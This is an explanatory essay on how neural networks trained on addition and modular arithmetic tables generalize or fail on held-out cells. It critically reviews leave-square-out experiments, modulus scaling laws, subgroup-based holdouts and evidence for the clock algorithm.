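*Nothing from Something* (2026) trained language models on arithmetic in which 0 appeared only as the last digit of an answer. After 50,000 steps, none could solve problems containing 0, although they did well on held-out problems without it. Two of the models had first trained on web text, one of them on an unfiltered version in which 0 would have been common. Like Marcus's copying network, that model had been trained on the missing feature in another task but didn't transfer it to the new one.

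## What happens when a block of the table is left out?

An experimenter can also leave out a block of cells while keeping every number in training. Suppose the held-out cells are those where both operands lie between 40 and 60. The number 45 still appears in sums such as 45 + 7 and 93 + 45, so its vector gets plenty of training, but the network never trains on a sum of two numbers from that range.

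In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do arithmetic by following rules or by relying on similar examples. They call a model's reasoning case-based if its accuracy on some problems drops sharply when related examples are removed from the training set. Rule-based reasoning doesn't depend on how the data are split, as long as the training set still contains what a learner needs to find the rule. Their method, Leave-Square-Out, removes a square from the table, trains a model on the rest and maps its accuracy cell by cell.

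### Squares cut out of ordinary addition

Hu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI had already trained on web text. They trained it further, for 100 epochs, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a random 70% of the table in training, it got all the other cells right. They then held out a 21 × 21 square centred on (50, 50), the 441 cells where both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained on the other 95.6% of the table. GPT-2 got the cells near the edges of the square right but failed in the middle, leaving what they call a hole in the accuracy map.

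Holes also appeared when the square was moved, when the table was enlarged to numbers below 500, and on four other tasks, including addition modulo 113. The numbers inside a square occur in fewer training cells than the others, but repeating some cells to even out the counts did not remove the hole.

*Case-Based or Rule-Based: How Do Transformers Do the Math?* concludes that transformers rely on surrounding training cases. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-2 answered every cell of a held-out square of side 10 correctly, but its accuracy fell as the square grew. In a small square, every held-out cell is close to a training cell.

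The perfect score at side 10 has another possible explanation, because these numbers are written in digits. A count for squares centred on (50, 50) shows how many held-out cells combine two tens digits that never occur together in training:

| Side | Numbers covered | Cells held out | Cells with an unseen pair of tens digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 to 55 | 121 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 to 60 | 441 | 400 |
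| 30 | 35 to 65 | 961 | 400 |
| 40 | 30 to 70 | 1,681 | 1,600 |

The held-out square of side 10 doesn't cover 40 to 44 or 56 to 59, so training still includes sums like 43 + 48. The square of side 20 covers all the forties and fifties, so training never includes a sum in which both operands have a 4 or a 5 in the tens place. That could explain why GPT-2 does so much worse at side 20 than at side 10. But it can't be the full explanation, because accuracy should then recover at side 30, where most of the held-out cells have pairs of tens digits that also appear in training. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy kept falling.

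So nearness probably does matter for GPT-2. A plausible reason is that 47 and 48 appear in similar places in ordinary text, so training on that text can give them similar vectors before the model is trained on any table.

### When the model writes out its steps

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the digit-by-digit working before the answer, a format known as a scratchpad. This raised accuracy a lot for squares of side 20 or more and changed where the model failed. At side 20, two triangles with almost zero accuracy replaced the hole in the middle.

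The smaller triangle contains sums such as 47 + 48. Adding the units, 7 + 8, gives 5 with a carry of 1, so the tens need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. No training cell includes that step, because it requires two numbers in the forties. The model does get 42 + 43 right. There the tens need only 4 + 4 = 8, which the model can learn from the units of sums like 14 + 24. The larger triangle contains sums such as 57 + 58, where the tens need 5 + 5 + 1 and a carry into the hundreds.

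Hu and colleagues take the triangles as further evidence of case-based reasoning, because the model repeats steps it has seen without extending them. But a model that had learned column addition as a list of single-digit facts would also fail in exactly these places. The lookup table of digit steps in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* has the same weakness.

The same count explains an error Hu and colleagues found in a larger model. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter design from Meta, from random starting weights on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The numbers ran up to 699 in ordinary notation, and the held-out square covered 280 to 420. The model correctly gave 400 + 388 = 788 in base 9, but it gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. They suggest that it was misled because 400 and 388 are consecutive in base 9. However, every number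 with 4 as its base-9 hundreds digit lies between 324 and 404 in ordinary notation, so all sums of two such numbers fall inside the square, and the model had never added 4 and 4 in the hundreds place. Hu and colleagues report that most of its errors were on sums of this kind.

### Models that bring knowledge with them

Pretraining on text changes the result, sometimes completely. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, the square showed no obvious hole. Accuracy instead dipped along diagonal bands that ran through both the training cells and the held-out ones. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole came back. The arithmetic was the same, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about digits during pretraining.

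Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, on base-9 sums of numbers up to 699. They left out the square where both addends were between 200 and 500, which was 18.5% of the table. The model scored 97.5% inside the square, compared with 99.98% on held-out cells after a random split. The errors clustered in one area, which they interpreted as case-based reasoning too.

That reading relies heavily on the 2.5% of cells the model got wrong. Each side of the square covers all the base-9 numbers with a hundreds digit of 3, 4 or 5, so about 65% of its cells combine hundreds digits that never meet in training. Even if every error fell on those cells, the model got about 96% of them right. A model that depended strictly on nearby cases would do far worse. The verdict also depends on the cut-off, since 97.5% passes a 95% threshold but fails a 98% one.

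These models are weak evidence of what a network learns from the table alone, because some of their knowledge of numbers came from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they trained a small network from scratch.

### The modulus-59 experiment

This experiment used the same set-up as Zhong and colleagues, who had studied the clock and pizza procedures. The network was a one-layer transformer with width 128, four attention heads and symbol encoding. It was trained on addition modulo 59 for 20,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. When trained on a random 80% of the table, the network got all the remaining cells right.

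Hu and colleagues changed only the split. They held out a square of side 16 centred on (29, 29), which covers the numbers from 21 to 37 on each axis. The square contains 17 × 17 = 289 of the 3,481 cells, so the network trained on 92% of the table. They ran the experiment five times, and their accuracy maps show areas of low accuracy inside the square, but they give no figure for the accuracy there. They report that held-out accuracy rose after the network had fitted its training cells, as in grokking, but remained well below training accuracy.

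By the usual cut-offs, the network generalized when trained on about 2,785 random cells and memorized when trained on 3,192 cells chosen another way. A longer run might have closed part of the gap, since 20,000 epochs is short compared with some grokking experiments, but it was long enough for the random split.

Hu and colleagues infer that even networks that can learn a systematic algorithm depend on seeing similar cases. One way to check this is to examine what the training cells still contain.

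The answers and operands in the left-out square are still common in training. Each answer occurs in 59 cells of the full table. The most common answer inside the square is 58, which fills the 17 cells running from 21 + 37 to 37 + 21. The other 42 cells with that answer are in training, and every other answer has at least 42 training cells too. Each number in the square also appears in 42 training cells as the first operand and in 42 as the second. With a random 20% of the table modulo 97, which was enough for several of Manir and Rupa's networks to generalize, each number appears in only about 19 training cells in each position.

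The training cells also determine every missing cell, even for a learner that assumes only that each answer occurs once per row and column. In row 21, the missing answers are 42 to 58. In column 37, they are 58 and 0 to 15. The only answer on both lists is 58, so 21 + 37 = 58. The next cell to the left must then be 57, the one after it 56, and so on. The remaining rows can be filled in the same way.

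A learner that adds positions can reach the middle of the square directly. Write $E_i$ for the position of the number i. The cells 29 + 0 and 9 + 20 both have the answer 29, and 29 + 20 and 49 + 0 both have the answer 49. All four are in training, and they give

$$E_{29} + E_0 = E_9 + E_{20}, \qquad E_{29} + E_{20} = E_{49} + E_0.$$

Adding the two equations and cancelling $E_0 + E_{20}$ leaves $2E_{29} = E_9 + E_{49}$. The training cell 9 + 49 has the answer 58, so 29 + 29 must also be 58.

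### Why nearness can't be the reason

The claim that the network needed nearby cells runs into a more basic problem, which shows up when the numbers are renamed. Multiply every number in the table by 7, modulo 59, including the answers. Every true sum stays true, because 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). The numbers from 21 to 37 turn into

2, 5, 9, 12, 16, 19, 23, 26, 29, 33, 36, 40, 43, 47, 50, 54 and 57.

The solid square becomes 289 separate held-out cells spread over the whole table, each surrounded on all eight sides by training cells. If Hu and colleagues are right, a network should find this split easy. GPT-2 had perfect accuracy on the square of side 10, whose central cell is six steps from the nearest training cell.

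But with symbol encoding, renaming the numbers only changes which random starting vector belongs to which token, so the network is as likely to fail on the scattered cells as on the solid square. Distance on the table therefore can't explain the failure.

This argument depends on the encoding. Modular multiplication is modular addition with the numbers renamed, and *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that networks that learn a vector for each number handle the two tasks alike, while a plain feedforward network without those vectors generalizes on addition but fails completely on multiplication. GPT-2 is closer to the second kind because pretraining has already arranged its representations of the numbers, so renaming them would change its task.

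Hu and colleagues could still be right in a looser sense. A trained network arranges the numbers on circles, and two numbers that are far apart on the table may be close on one of those circles. The network might depend on cells that are near each other on the circles. Testing this would require examining the weights of the failed networks, but the published experiment reports only accuracy maps.

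### What the renaming leaves unchanged

The left-out square is symmetric about the diagonal, so whenever (a, b) is missing, (b, a) is missing too. Leaving it out therefore gives the kind of split that stopped grokking in Tian and colleagues' experiments, and renaming the numbers doesn't change this.

Mirror images are unlikely to be the main cause, though. The training set covers 1,617 of the table's 1,770 mirror pairs, or 91%, and the networks of Tian and colleagues grokked once coverage reached about 70%. Most of the networks in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also generalized without mirror images, with far fewer training cells on a table of almost the same size.

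Renaming also preserves the fact that the 17 numbers in the square are never paired with one another in training, only with the other 42. Under a random split, every group of 17 numbers has some of its pairs in the training set, so any procedure that fails on pairs within a group would make training errors, which the loss would penalize. With the square removed, the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the pairs inside it. This is more like the missing clusters in the experiments of Carvalho and colleagues than a shortage of neighbours.

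This is only a candidate explanation, but it would be easy to test. An experimenter could pick 17 numbers at random, hold out all the sums among them, and see whether the network fails as often. If it does, the even spacing of the 17 numbers doesn't matter. Holding out a block away from the diagonal, with rows 0 to 16 and columns 30 to 46, would put all the mirror images back in the training set and show how much they contribute.

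A thinner pattern of gaps seems to do less harm. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) used a data set modulo 53 without the pairs of operands that differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8, and the network still grokked. These pairs form diagonal stripes that take only a few cells from each row, so every number still appears with most of the others. The removed pairs were not in the test set either, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can predict them. When the data set also kept only one member of each mirror pair, the network did not grok with 50% of the data used for training, but it reached 98.4% accuracy with 80%.

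### A missing entry that leaves a trace

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives direct evidence that a transformer can get a case right when all the nearby cases point to the wrong answer. Gray trained small two-layer transformers on rows of zeros and ones that change step by step. In the strictest version, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal by ignoring the network's output wherever that pattern occurred.

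Changing any single cell of a pattern changes the answer, so the three patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that methods that predict from similar examples, such as a vote among the nearest ones, must get the missing pattern wrong. But some of the transformers got it right, with 8 of 80 runs succeeding in 50 epochs. For patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded with 220 epochs. All ten runs succeeded on a rule with a wider neighbourhood, where 8 of 32 patterns were missing.

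The networks could do this because the missing pattern still affected the training loss. They predicted four steps in a row, each from the one before, so a wrong value at a hidden position caused errors in later predictions that counted toward the loss. When Gray trained the networks to predict only one step, none of the ten runs recovered the missing patterns. Their average accuracy was 63.1%, about what they would get by always giving the most common hidden answer.

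Only the single-step version resembles an operation table. If a network adds 29 and 29 incorrectly, the mistake doesn't raise its loss on any training cell, because none of them uses the result. Gray's experiment therefore disproves the general claim that transformers can only extend from similar cases, but it is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding under their conditions. It suggests that longer sums could help. If a network also had to compute a + b + c using its own value of a + b, the cells in the square would affect the loss even though their answers never appeared.

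### Adding waves to the architecture

The clock algorithm needs sines and cosines, which an ordinary transformer has to build up from other operations. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, supplied them directly and repeated the leave-square-out test. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, normally works on linear combinations of the token vectors X. In FANformer, it works on

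$$X_F = [\cos(W_p X) \,\Vert\, \sin(W_p X) \,\Vert\, (W_{\bar p} X + B_{\bar p})],$$

where the W and B terms are adjustable weights and the double bars join the three parts into one list of features. Some of the features are thus waves, whose frequencies the network learns, and the rest are the usual linear ones.

Dong and colleagues compared FANformer-1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of text, with OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer of the same size. They then fine-tuned both models for 500 epochs on addition modulo 113, leaving out the 441 cells around (56, 56), and separately on the function a + 2b + 3, leaving out a square of the same size. Both models fitted their training cells almost perfectly. Inside the square, the ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while FANformer showed no obvious drop in accuracy on either task. The held-out accuracies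 are presented only as plots.

The ordinary transformer's failure also counts against a purely digit-based explanation. This square covers 46 to 66 in both operands, and only 100 of its 441 cells combine tens digits that never appear together in training. That is far too few to explain an accuracy near zero.

FANformer's success is harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues attribute it to a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules, but the two models differ in more than their attention. They were pretrained separately, OLMo-1B on at least twice as much text, and FANformer-1B averaged higher on general language benchmarks (65.6% against 60.4%). It may have come out of pretraining with a better grasp of numbers. The function a + 2b + 3 also doesn't wrap around, so built-in periodicity isn't an obvious help, although the last digit of its answers does repeat in a cycle.

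Training a small network with built-in waves and symbol encoding on the modulus-59 split would isolate the effect of the architecture. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives some reason to expect an improvement, because it shows that two-layer networks with sine units can represent modular addition compactly and learn it from relatively few samples. But such guarantees normally assume that training and test cells come from the same random draw, and a held-out block breaks that assumption.

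### Is sensitivity to the split a property of the network?

The modulus-59 result challenges the view that training on enough cells always leads a network to the general rule. Varma and colleagues' account, for example, depends on the number of training cells, and 92% of the table should be more than enough. Whether the result shows that the networks reason from cases depends on how one defines case-based reasoning.

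If a network trained on a random 80% of the table modulo 59 answers every cell correctly, including the 289 in the square, the experiment of Hu and colleagues does not count against it. They trained a different network on a different split, and that network failed. Changing the split changes the outcome of training, but it does not change the first network's weights. If those weights carry out the clock algorithm, it would be odd to call the network case-based because another network trained on different cells failed.

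The definition makes more sense as a description of the learner, meaning the architecture together with its training recipe. A learner is unreliable in a way that matters if it finds the rule from one set of cells but misses it from a larger set that also determines the whole table. Hu and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion about the learner, writing that the ability to learn algorithms in grokking depends on certain cases. But every learner needs some cases, so they require the training set to provide whatever is necessary to learn the rule. In practice, they check that every token in the held-out cells also appears in training. One could equally require every digit step to appear, and the scratchpad failures at 47 + 48 would then count as a fault in the training set.

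Their paper also contains a criterion that classifies those same models differently. It counts a model as rule-based if the model needs only a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. Unit rules are the basic facts that a procedure relies on, such as 2 + 7 = 9 in adding 42 and 57. Column addition easily meets this condition. By this criterion, GPT-2 with a scratchpad follows rules but lacked a few of them, whereas it is case-based if a rule-based model's performance must not depend on how the data are split.

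The split standard also makes it hard to establish that a model follows rules. When the pretrained Llama-2-7B showed no hole, Hu and colleagues noted that this didn't prove it was following rules, because they might have removed the wrong cases and another split might expose a dependence. They had another reason for doubt, since the model's accuracy fell to 51% on six-digit sums. But if a model has to pass every possible split to count as rule-based, no finite set of experiments can show that it is.

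An ungrokking experiment could test whether training without the square fails to find the rule or fails to keep it. A network would first train on the whole table modulo 59 until it runs the clock algorithm, then continue on only the 3,192 cells outside the square. If it still answered correctly in the square, the training recipe could sustain the rule, and Hu and colleagues' networks would have failed to find it. If it began to get the square wrong, training on the remaining cells would be favouring some other solution, even in a network that already had the right one.

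## How does the choice of modulus change the verdict?

Papers on grokking usually quote a training fraction, but what a fraction contains depends on the modulus. A random 30% of the addition table gives a network the following at three moduli:

| Modulus | Training cells | Training cells with a given operand | Training cells with a given answer | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,044 | 35 | 18 | 1.7% |
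| 113 | 3,831 | 68 | 34 | 0.9% |
| 997 | 298,203 | 598 | 299 | 0.1% |

The table modulo p has p² cells, but a learner that adds angles needs a minimum of only 2p − 1 of them. A random 30% of the table therefore contains about 9 times that minimum modulo 59, 17 times modulo 113 and 150 times modulo 997.

Memorizing gets harder as the table grows. The two-layer transformer of Power and colleagues has about 400,000 parameters, and would have about 630,000 if it had to represent 997 numbers. At the storage rate estimated in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, memorizing 30% of the table would take about 2% of the network's capacity modulo 59, but roughly six times its capacity modulo 997. With modulus 997, the network can fit its training cells only by finding some regularity in them, so it can't memorize them all first and generalize later.

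Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found the same effect in a simpler, two-layer network: the smallest training fraction at which it generalizes falls as the modulus p grows. Gromov suggests that larger moduli make the task simpler. The network has 3Np weights, where N is the number of hidden units, so with 500 hidden units it has about 25 weights for each cell of the table modulo 59 and 1.5 modulo 997.

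### Grokking can disappear because the network does well

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye used half of the division table to fit formulas for memorization time and generalization time at ten primes between 97 and 139. In these formulas, memorization time rises exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the training answers fill. That share grows with the modulus, and beyond a modulus of about 168 the formulas predict that memorization is not faster than generalization at any network size.

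This prediction about moduli outside the fitted range was roughly right. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested showed a delay in all ten seeds. At 173, 181 and 191 some sizes still did, which is compatible with the wide uncertainty on the estimate (149 to 193). The criterion is strict, since a single seed without a delay disqualifies a size. Still, changing only the modulus and the network size moves the same operation, at the same training fraction, from "generalized late" towards "generalized promptly".

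### How many cells does theory require?

To predict the critical dataset size at one modulus from a measurement at another, we need to know how it grows with the modulus p. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this growth depends on whether the network forms new features.

Early in training, a wide network's weights often change so little that it behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method fixes in advance how similar any two inputs are, and answers a new cell with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cells. Mohamadi and colleagues consider kernel methods that are unaffected by shuffling the rows, columns and answers of the table, as is the case for a randomly initialized network with symbol encoding. They prove that there is a constant C such that, with fewer than Cp² training cells, any such method has an expected squared error at least half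 that of a network that always outputs zero.

The reason is a counting argument. With n training cells, the learner can only combine n fixed functions. Because of the symmetry, learning the addition table is as hard as learning all its shuffled versions with the same functions, and n functions can't come close to all of those tables unless n is a constant share of the cells. So more data per number doesn't help this learner, which needs the same fraction at every modulus. (A learner that knows only the Latin property is in a similar position, since its minimum stays near a quarter of the table.)

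The theorem is about squared error, not accuracy. A network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the top score every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a version for accuracy also holds. They don't give a value for C, so an experimenter can't tell from the theorem where the limit lies.

Their result for networks that do form features covers one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Suppose that no weight exceeds a fixed size, that the hidden layer's width is at most proportional to p, and that the n training cells are random. Then, with high probability,

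$$\text{error on the whole table} \;\le\; \text{share of training cells with margin below } p \;+\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}\right).$$

The margin of a cell is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If a network fits all its training cells with a margin of at least p, the first term is zero, and the second is small once n is well above $p^{5/3}$. This threshold is about $p^{-1/3}$ of the table, a share that shrinks as the modulus grows.

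Mohamadi and colleagues construct weights by hand that meet these conditions, but they have only experimental evidence that gradient descent finds such weights. With $2p^{5/3}$ training cells, which is 41% of the table modulo 113 and 26% modulo 433, their networks generalized while the largest weights stayed about the same size. Networks at larger moduli took more steps, so a fixed limit on steps puts them at a disadvantage. In a separate sweep over six moduli from 113 to 613, the best held-out accuracy was consistent with the $p^{5/3}$ rule.

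The network's built-in similarity measure barely changed until the network had fitted its training cells, and then it changed drastically, as the account requires. The same happened in a one-layer transformer at three moduli, but the theorems don't apply there because nobody has shown that training with AdamW starts out like a kernel method.

### A lower estimate

Yuandong Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, comes to a smaller number. (He is not the Tian of the mirror-pair experiments.) He also studies a two-layer network, trained with squared error, and asks what each hidden unit learns once the output layer has fitted the training cells using random features. Under his approximations the units don't yet affect one another, and each one climbs an energy function,

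$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \sigma(Xw)\rVert^2,$$

where X holds the inputs, w the unit's weights, σ its activation function and Ỹ the correct answers with their average subtracted. The energy is high when the unit's output is strongly related to the answers. If the activation is squaring and the network sees the whole addition table, for an odd modulus the only peaks are single waves, of the kind the clock algorithm uses.

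Taking cells away deforms this landscape. Yuandong Tian proves that with a random sample of the order of p log p cells, the wave peaks survive with high probability. That would be a share of about log p/p. The theorems fix only the rate of growth, so they need a starting point before they give percentages. If 30% were just enough modulo 59, and logarithmic factors hidden in the $p^{5/3}$ rule are ignored, the share needed elsewhere would be:

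| How the required number of cells grows | p = 59 | p = 113 | p = 997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As p² (fixed similarities) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| As $p^{5/3}$ (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| As p log p (Yuandong Tian) | 30% | 18% | 3% |

The last two rows are consistent because the rules set different requirements. One gives the number of cells at which every small-weight network with a wide margin must generalize. The other gives the number at which the right features can still be found, which is a weaker requirement. Training may not reach a surviving peak, because peaks that correspond to memorization can exist alongside it. Modulo 127, with 20% of the table, the learning rate decided the verdict. The Adam optimizer found the waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 it found a memorizing solution with higher energy.

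Yuandong Tian's experiments used 2,048 hidden units and 20 seeds for each setting. The training fraction at which held-out accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 fell as the modulus p grew, closely following log p/p. Mohamadi and colleagues see support for their own, slower rate over a range of moduli in which the two rates differ by a factor of about 2.3. They used a different loss and training recipe from Tian's, so it's hard to say whether either set of experiments is evidence against the other's rate.

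### A threshold that didn't move

Bi and colleagues found a transition at a training fraction of about 0.4, with no significant drift across primes from 53 to 397, which fits neither rule. If the threshold were 0.42 modulo 149, it would be about 0.30 modulo 397 under the $p^{5/3}$ rule and about 0.19 under the p log p rule. Both values are below the range of 0.36 to 0.46 that the denser sweep covered.

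Their method comes from physics, where finite-size analysis separates real phase transitions from changes that are merely steep. A real transition sharpens as the system grows, and certain ratios, plotted for systems of different sizes, cross at the same point. Bi and colleagues use the modulus as the size. What they measure is not accuracy but the spread of the network's internal representations on held-out cells, specifically

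$$m = \log\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}.$$

This number rises when the representation collapses onto a few directions, as it does when a network forms a few waves. For each modulus and fraction they then compute, over 50 runs,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets mean averages over the runs. U equals 2/3 when all runs agree and falls when a few of them stand out. The curves of U against the training fraction cross near a common value, which is the reported threshold.

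The evidence for a sharp change is reasonably good. It comes from comparing two formulas for how the largest variation between runs changes with the modulus, one in which it keeps growing and one in which it levels off. The gaps in the model-comparison score imply that the levelling-off formula leaves about 2.4 times the squared error of the growing one on the 13 primes of the main sweep, and 16 times on the six primes of the denser sweep. But the comparison included only one levelling-off formula, and the largest prime is less than ten times the smallest.

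I'm less convinced by the paper's conclusion about the threshold's location. The threshold is defined by m, and the paper doesn't show that held-out accuracy crosses 95% at the same fraction. It averages crossings only along a "dominant branch", leaving out stray ones. It also describes m as always positive, which is true only if the five largest directions hold more than half of the variance. Every run stopped at 40,000 steps of 512 cells each. At α = 0.4 this is about 2,200 passes through the training cells modulo 149 and about 320 modulo 397. If larger moduli need more steps, as in the experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues, the cap could keep the threshold from falling. Rerunning the largest primes with more steps would test this.

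Bi and colleagues also leave open what kind of transition this is. In the denser sweep, U went negative at the two largest primes, which in physics can indicate an abrupt transition where two states coexist, like ice and water. But such a transition should split the runs into two clusters, which didn't happen.

### Operand range is not the modulus

When a table includes all p² cells, the modulus p sets both the number of operands and the number of answers. Tian and colleagues separated the two in their experiments on $x^y$. In one sweep they raised the modulus from 97 to 1997 and used the whole table each time. In another they kept the modulus at 1997, limited the operands to 0 through n − 1, and raised n from 97 to 1997. For each table they trained on a random half of the cells and tried up to 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

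As the modulus grew, memorization became rarer and then disappeared, replaced by prompt generalization, and grokking appeared mainly at intermediate moduli. When only the operand range grew, prompt generalization replaced memorization in much the same way, but no combination produced grokking at any range. With the modulus fixed at 997, grokking reappeared at ranges of 197, 397 and 597.

| Modulus | Operand range | Cells in the table | Average training cells per answer | Any grokking? |
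|---|---|---|---|---|
| 997 | 97 | 9,409 | 5 | No |
| 997 | 197 | 38,809 | 19 | Yes |
| 997 | 397 | 157,609 | 79 | Yes |
| 997 | 797 | 635,209 | 319 | No |
| 1997 | 97 | 9,409 | 2 | No |
| 1997 | 397 | 157,609 | 39 | No |
| 1997 | 797 | 635,209 | 159 | No |

Changing the modulus can change the task even when the operands and the number of cells stay the same. For a prime modulus m, the powers of a number repeat after at most m − 1 steps, so exponents from 0 to 96 cover a complete cycle modulo 97 but only about a twentieth of the longest cycles modulo 1997. In addition, the sum of two numbers from 0 to 96 is at most 192, so it never wraps around modulo 997 or 1997, and the two tables are identical. A network that filled in every missing cell would have learned ordinary addition, and it could not have learned the modulus from its training.

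Tian and colleagues explain the sweeps with two thresholds for the information in the training cells. The task becomes learnable above one threshold, and a network of a given size no longer memorizes first above the other. On this account, the training cells modulo 1997 exceed what the network can memorize before they contain enough information about the task. They reasoned that an easier task would create a range between the thresholds, and lowering the modulus to 997 did so. This supports the idea, but without a measure of the information, the thresholds could be made to fit almost any pattern of phases afterwards.

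The comparison has several problems. Training gets shorter as the tables grow, from 150,000 epochs at a range of 97 to 2,000 at 1997. According to the paper, larger tables get more weight updates in total, but its formula and batch sizes give 150,000 updates at the smallest range and about 62,000 at the largest. A network that would have generalized late therefore has less time to do it at larger ranges, which may matter at 797, where grokking stopped. Every combination for a given table also used the same split and the same starting weights. Two of the seven moduli in the first sweep, 297 and 597, aren't prime, so that sweep changes the structure of the task as well as its size.

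### Prime and composite moduli

A composite modulus has subgroups, which are sets of numbers whose sums stay inside the set, such as the even numbers modulo 96. A prime modulus has only two, 0 alone and the whole set, which is why Bi and colleagues chose only primes.

A prime modulus removes the nontrivial proper subgroups from addition, but not from multiplication. With symbol encoding, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding their exponents modulo p − 1, and p − 1 is composite for every prime above 3. The division run of Power and colleagues, at modulus 97, is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with an added row of zeros.

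Gromov trained networks to multiply but found a formula for the weights only for addition. That formula also works for multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p if each number is replaced by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed generator, and the formula's waves are made to repeat every p − 1 steps. Zero has no exponent and needs separate treatment.

Subgroups let a network learn part of the rule before it learns the whole. Yuandong Tian points out that some waves modulo 15 depend only on a number's remainder after division by 3, or by 5. An even modulus also has a wave that alternates between +1 and −1, and its energy peak is twice as high as the others. For multiplication modulo 97, this wave separates squares from non-squares. A network that had learned only this distinction could narrow each held-out answer down to 48 candidates and would score about 2%. A network that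 had learned the answer's exponent modulo 32 but not modulo 3 could narrow it down to three candidates and would score about 33%. The usual cut-offs would label both networks as memorizers.

In Yuandong Tian's experiments, the amount of data needed followed the same log p/p curve for prime moduli, composite moduli, and products of smaller groups. Some of those products repeat the composite test, however. For example, pairing addition modulo 4 with addition modulo 7 is equivalent to addition modulo 28, because 4 and 7 share no factor greater than 1.

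### Holding out part of a subgroup pattern

The difference may be small with random splits, but it can be larger with structured holdouts. For example, holding out every sum of two odd numbers in addition modulo 96 leaves 75% of the table, or 6,912 cells, for training, which is plenty by the standards of most grokking experiments. Every number still appears in at least 96 of those cells, and every answer in at least 48.

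Renaming every odd number x as x + 2, in both operands and answers, and leaving the even numbers alone turns the training set into itself. Sums of an even and an odd number stay correct because the odd operand and the odd answer both go up by 2, and sums of two even numbers don't change. The same renaming turns the held-out cell 1 + 1 into 3 + 3, then 5 + 5, and so on. If a network starts from random weights and its inputs are only symbols, nothing in the training set distinguishes these cells. Over many random starts, it will therefore give any particular even answer equally often for each of them. But the correct answers to 1 + 1, 3 + 3, 5 + 5, up to 47 + 47, are 24 different numbers: 2, 6, 10, up to 94. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed one in 24, or about 4%, and the same argument covers the other held-out cells.

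No training recipe that treats the symbols alike can overcome this limit, even with a larger network or a longer run. A network that received the numbers as digits or as points on a circle might do better, because its input would distinguish 1 from 3. For multiplication modulo 97, the equivalent holdout is every product of two non-squares.

Other holdouts based on subgroups leave enough information. Modulo 15, suppose that the experimenter withholds every sum of two multiples of 3. The training cells 3 + 7 and 5 + 5 share the answer 10, 6 + 2 and 4 + 4 share the answer 8, and 7 + 2 and 5 + 4 share the answer 9. In terms of the positions $E_i$,

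$$E_3 + E_7 = 2E_5, \qquad E_6 + E_2 = 2E_4, \qquad E_7 + E_2 = E_5 + E_4.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $E_3 + E_6 = E_5 + E_4$. The training cell 5 + 4 has the answer 9, so the missing cell 3 + 6 must also have the answer 9. A network that failed on this holdout would be failing on cells whose answers its training data determine, whereas the training data don't determine the sums of odd numbers modulo 96.

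## Does filling in missing cells count as learning an algorithm?

Suppose the training cells determine the missing ones, and a network gets every missing cell right. Some researchers would say it has learned an algorithm, because its weights contain a procedure that explains the answers. Others would say it has completed one grid and can do nothing else. A middle position is that whether it has learned an algorithm depends on which other explanations the held-out cells rule out.

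### The case for yes

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the table modulo 113, and it answered almost all of the other cells correctly. It must have learned something from the training cells that let it work out the rest, but the accuracy score doesn't identify what. The argument that it learned an algorithm rests on what the team found inside the network.

Their most convincing test swapped the network's output for a formula. For each cell the network produces 113 scores, one per candidate answer, or about 1.4 million scores for the whole table. The clock algorithm predicts that these scores have the form

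$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

with one coefficient $\alpha_k$ for each of the five waves. With the five coefficients fitted to the data, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. When the team used the formula's scores in place of the network's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% of the variation that the formula misses therefore seems to be clutter that slightly hurts the network.

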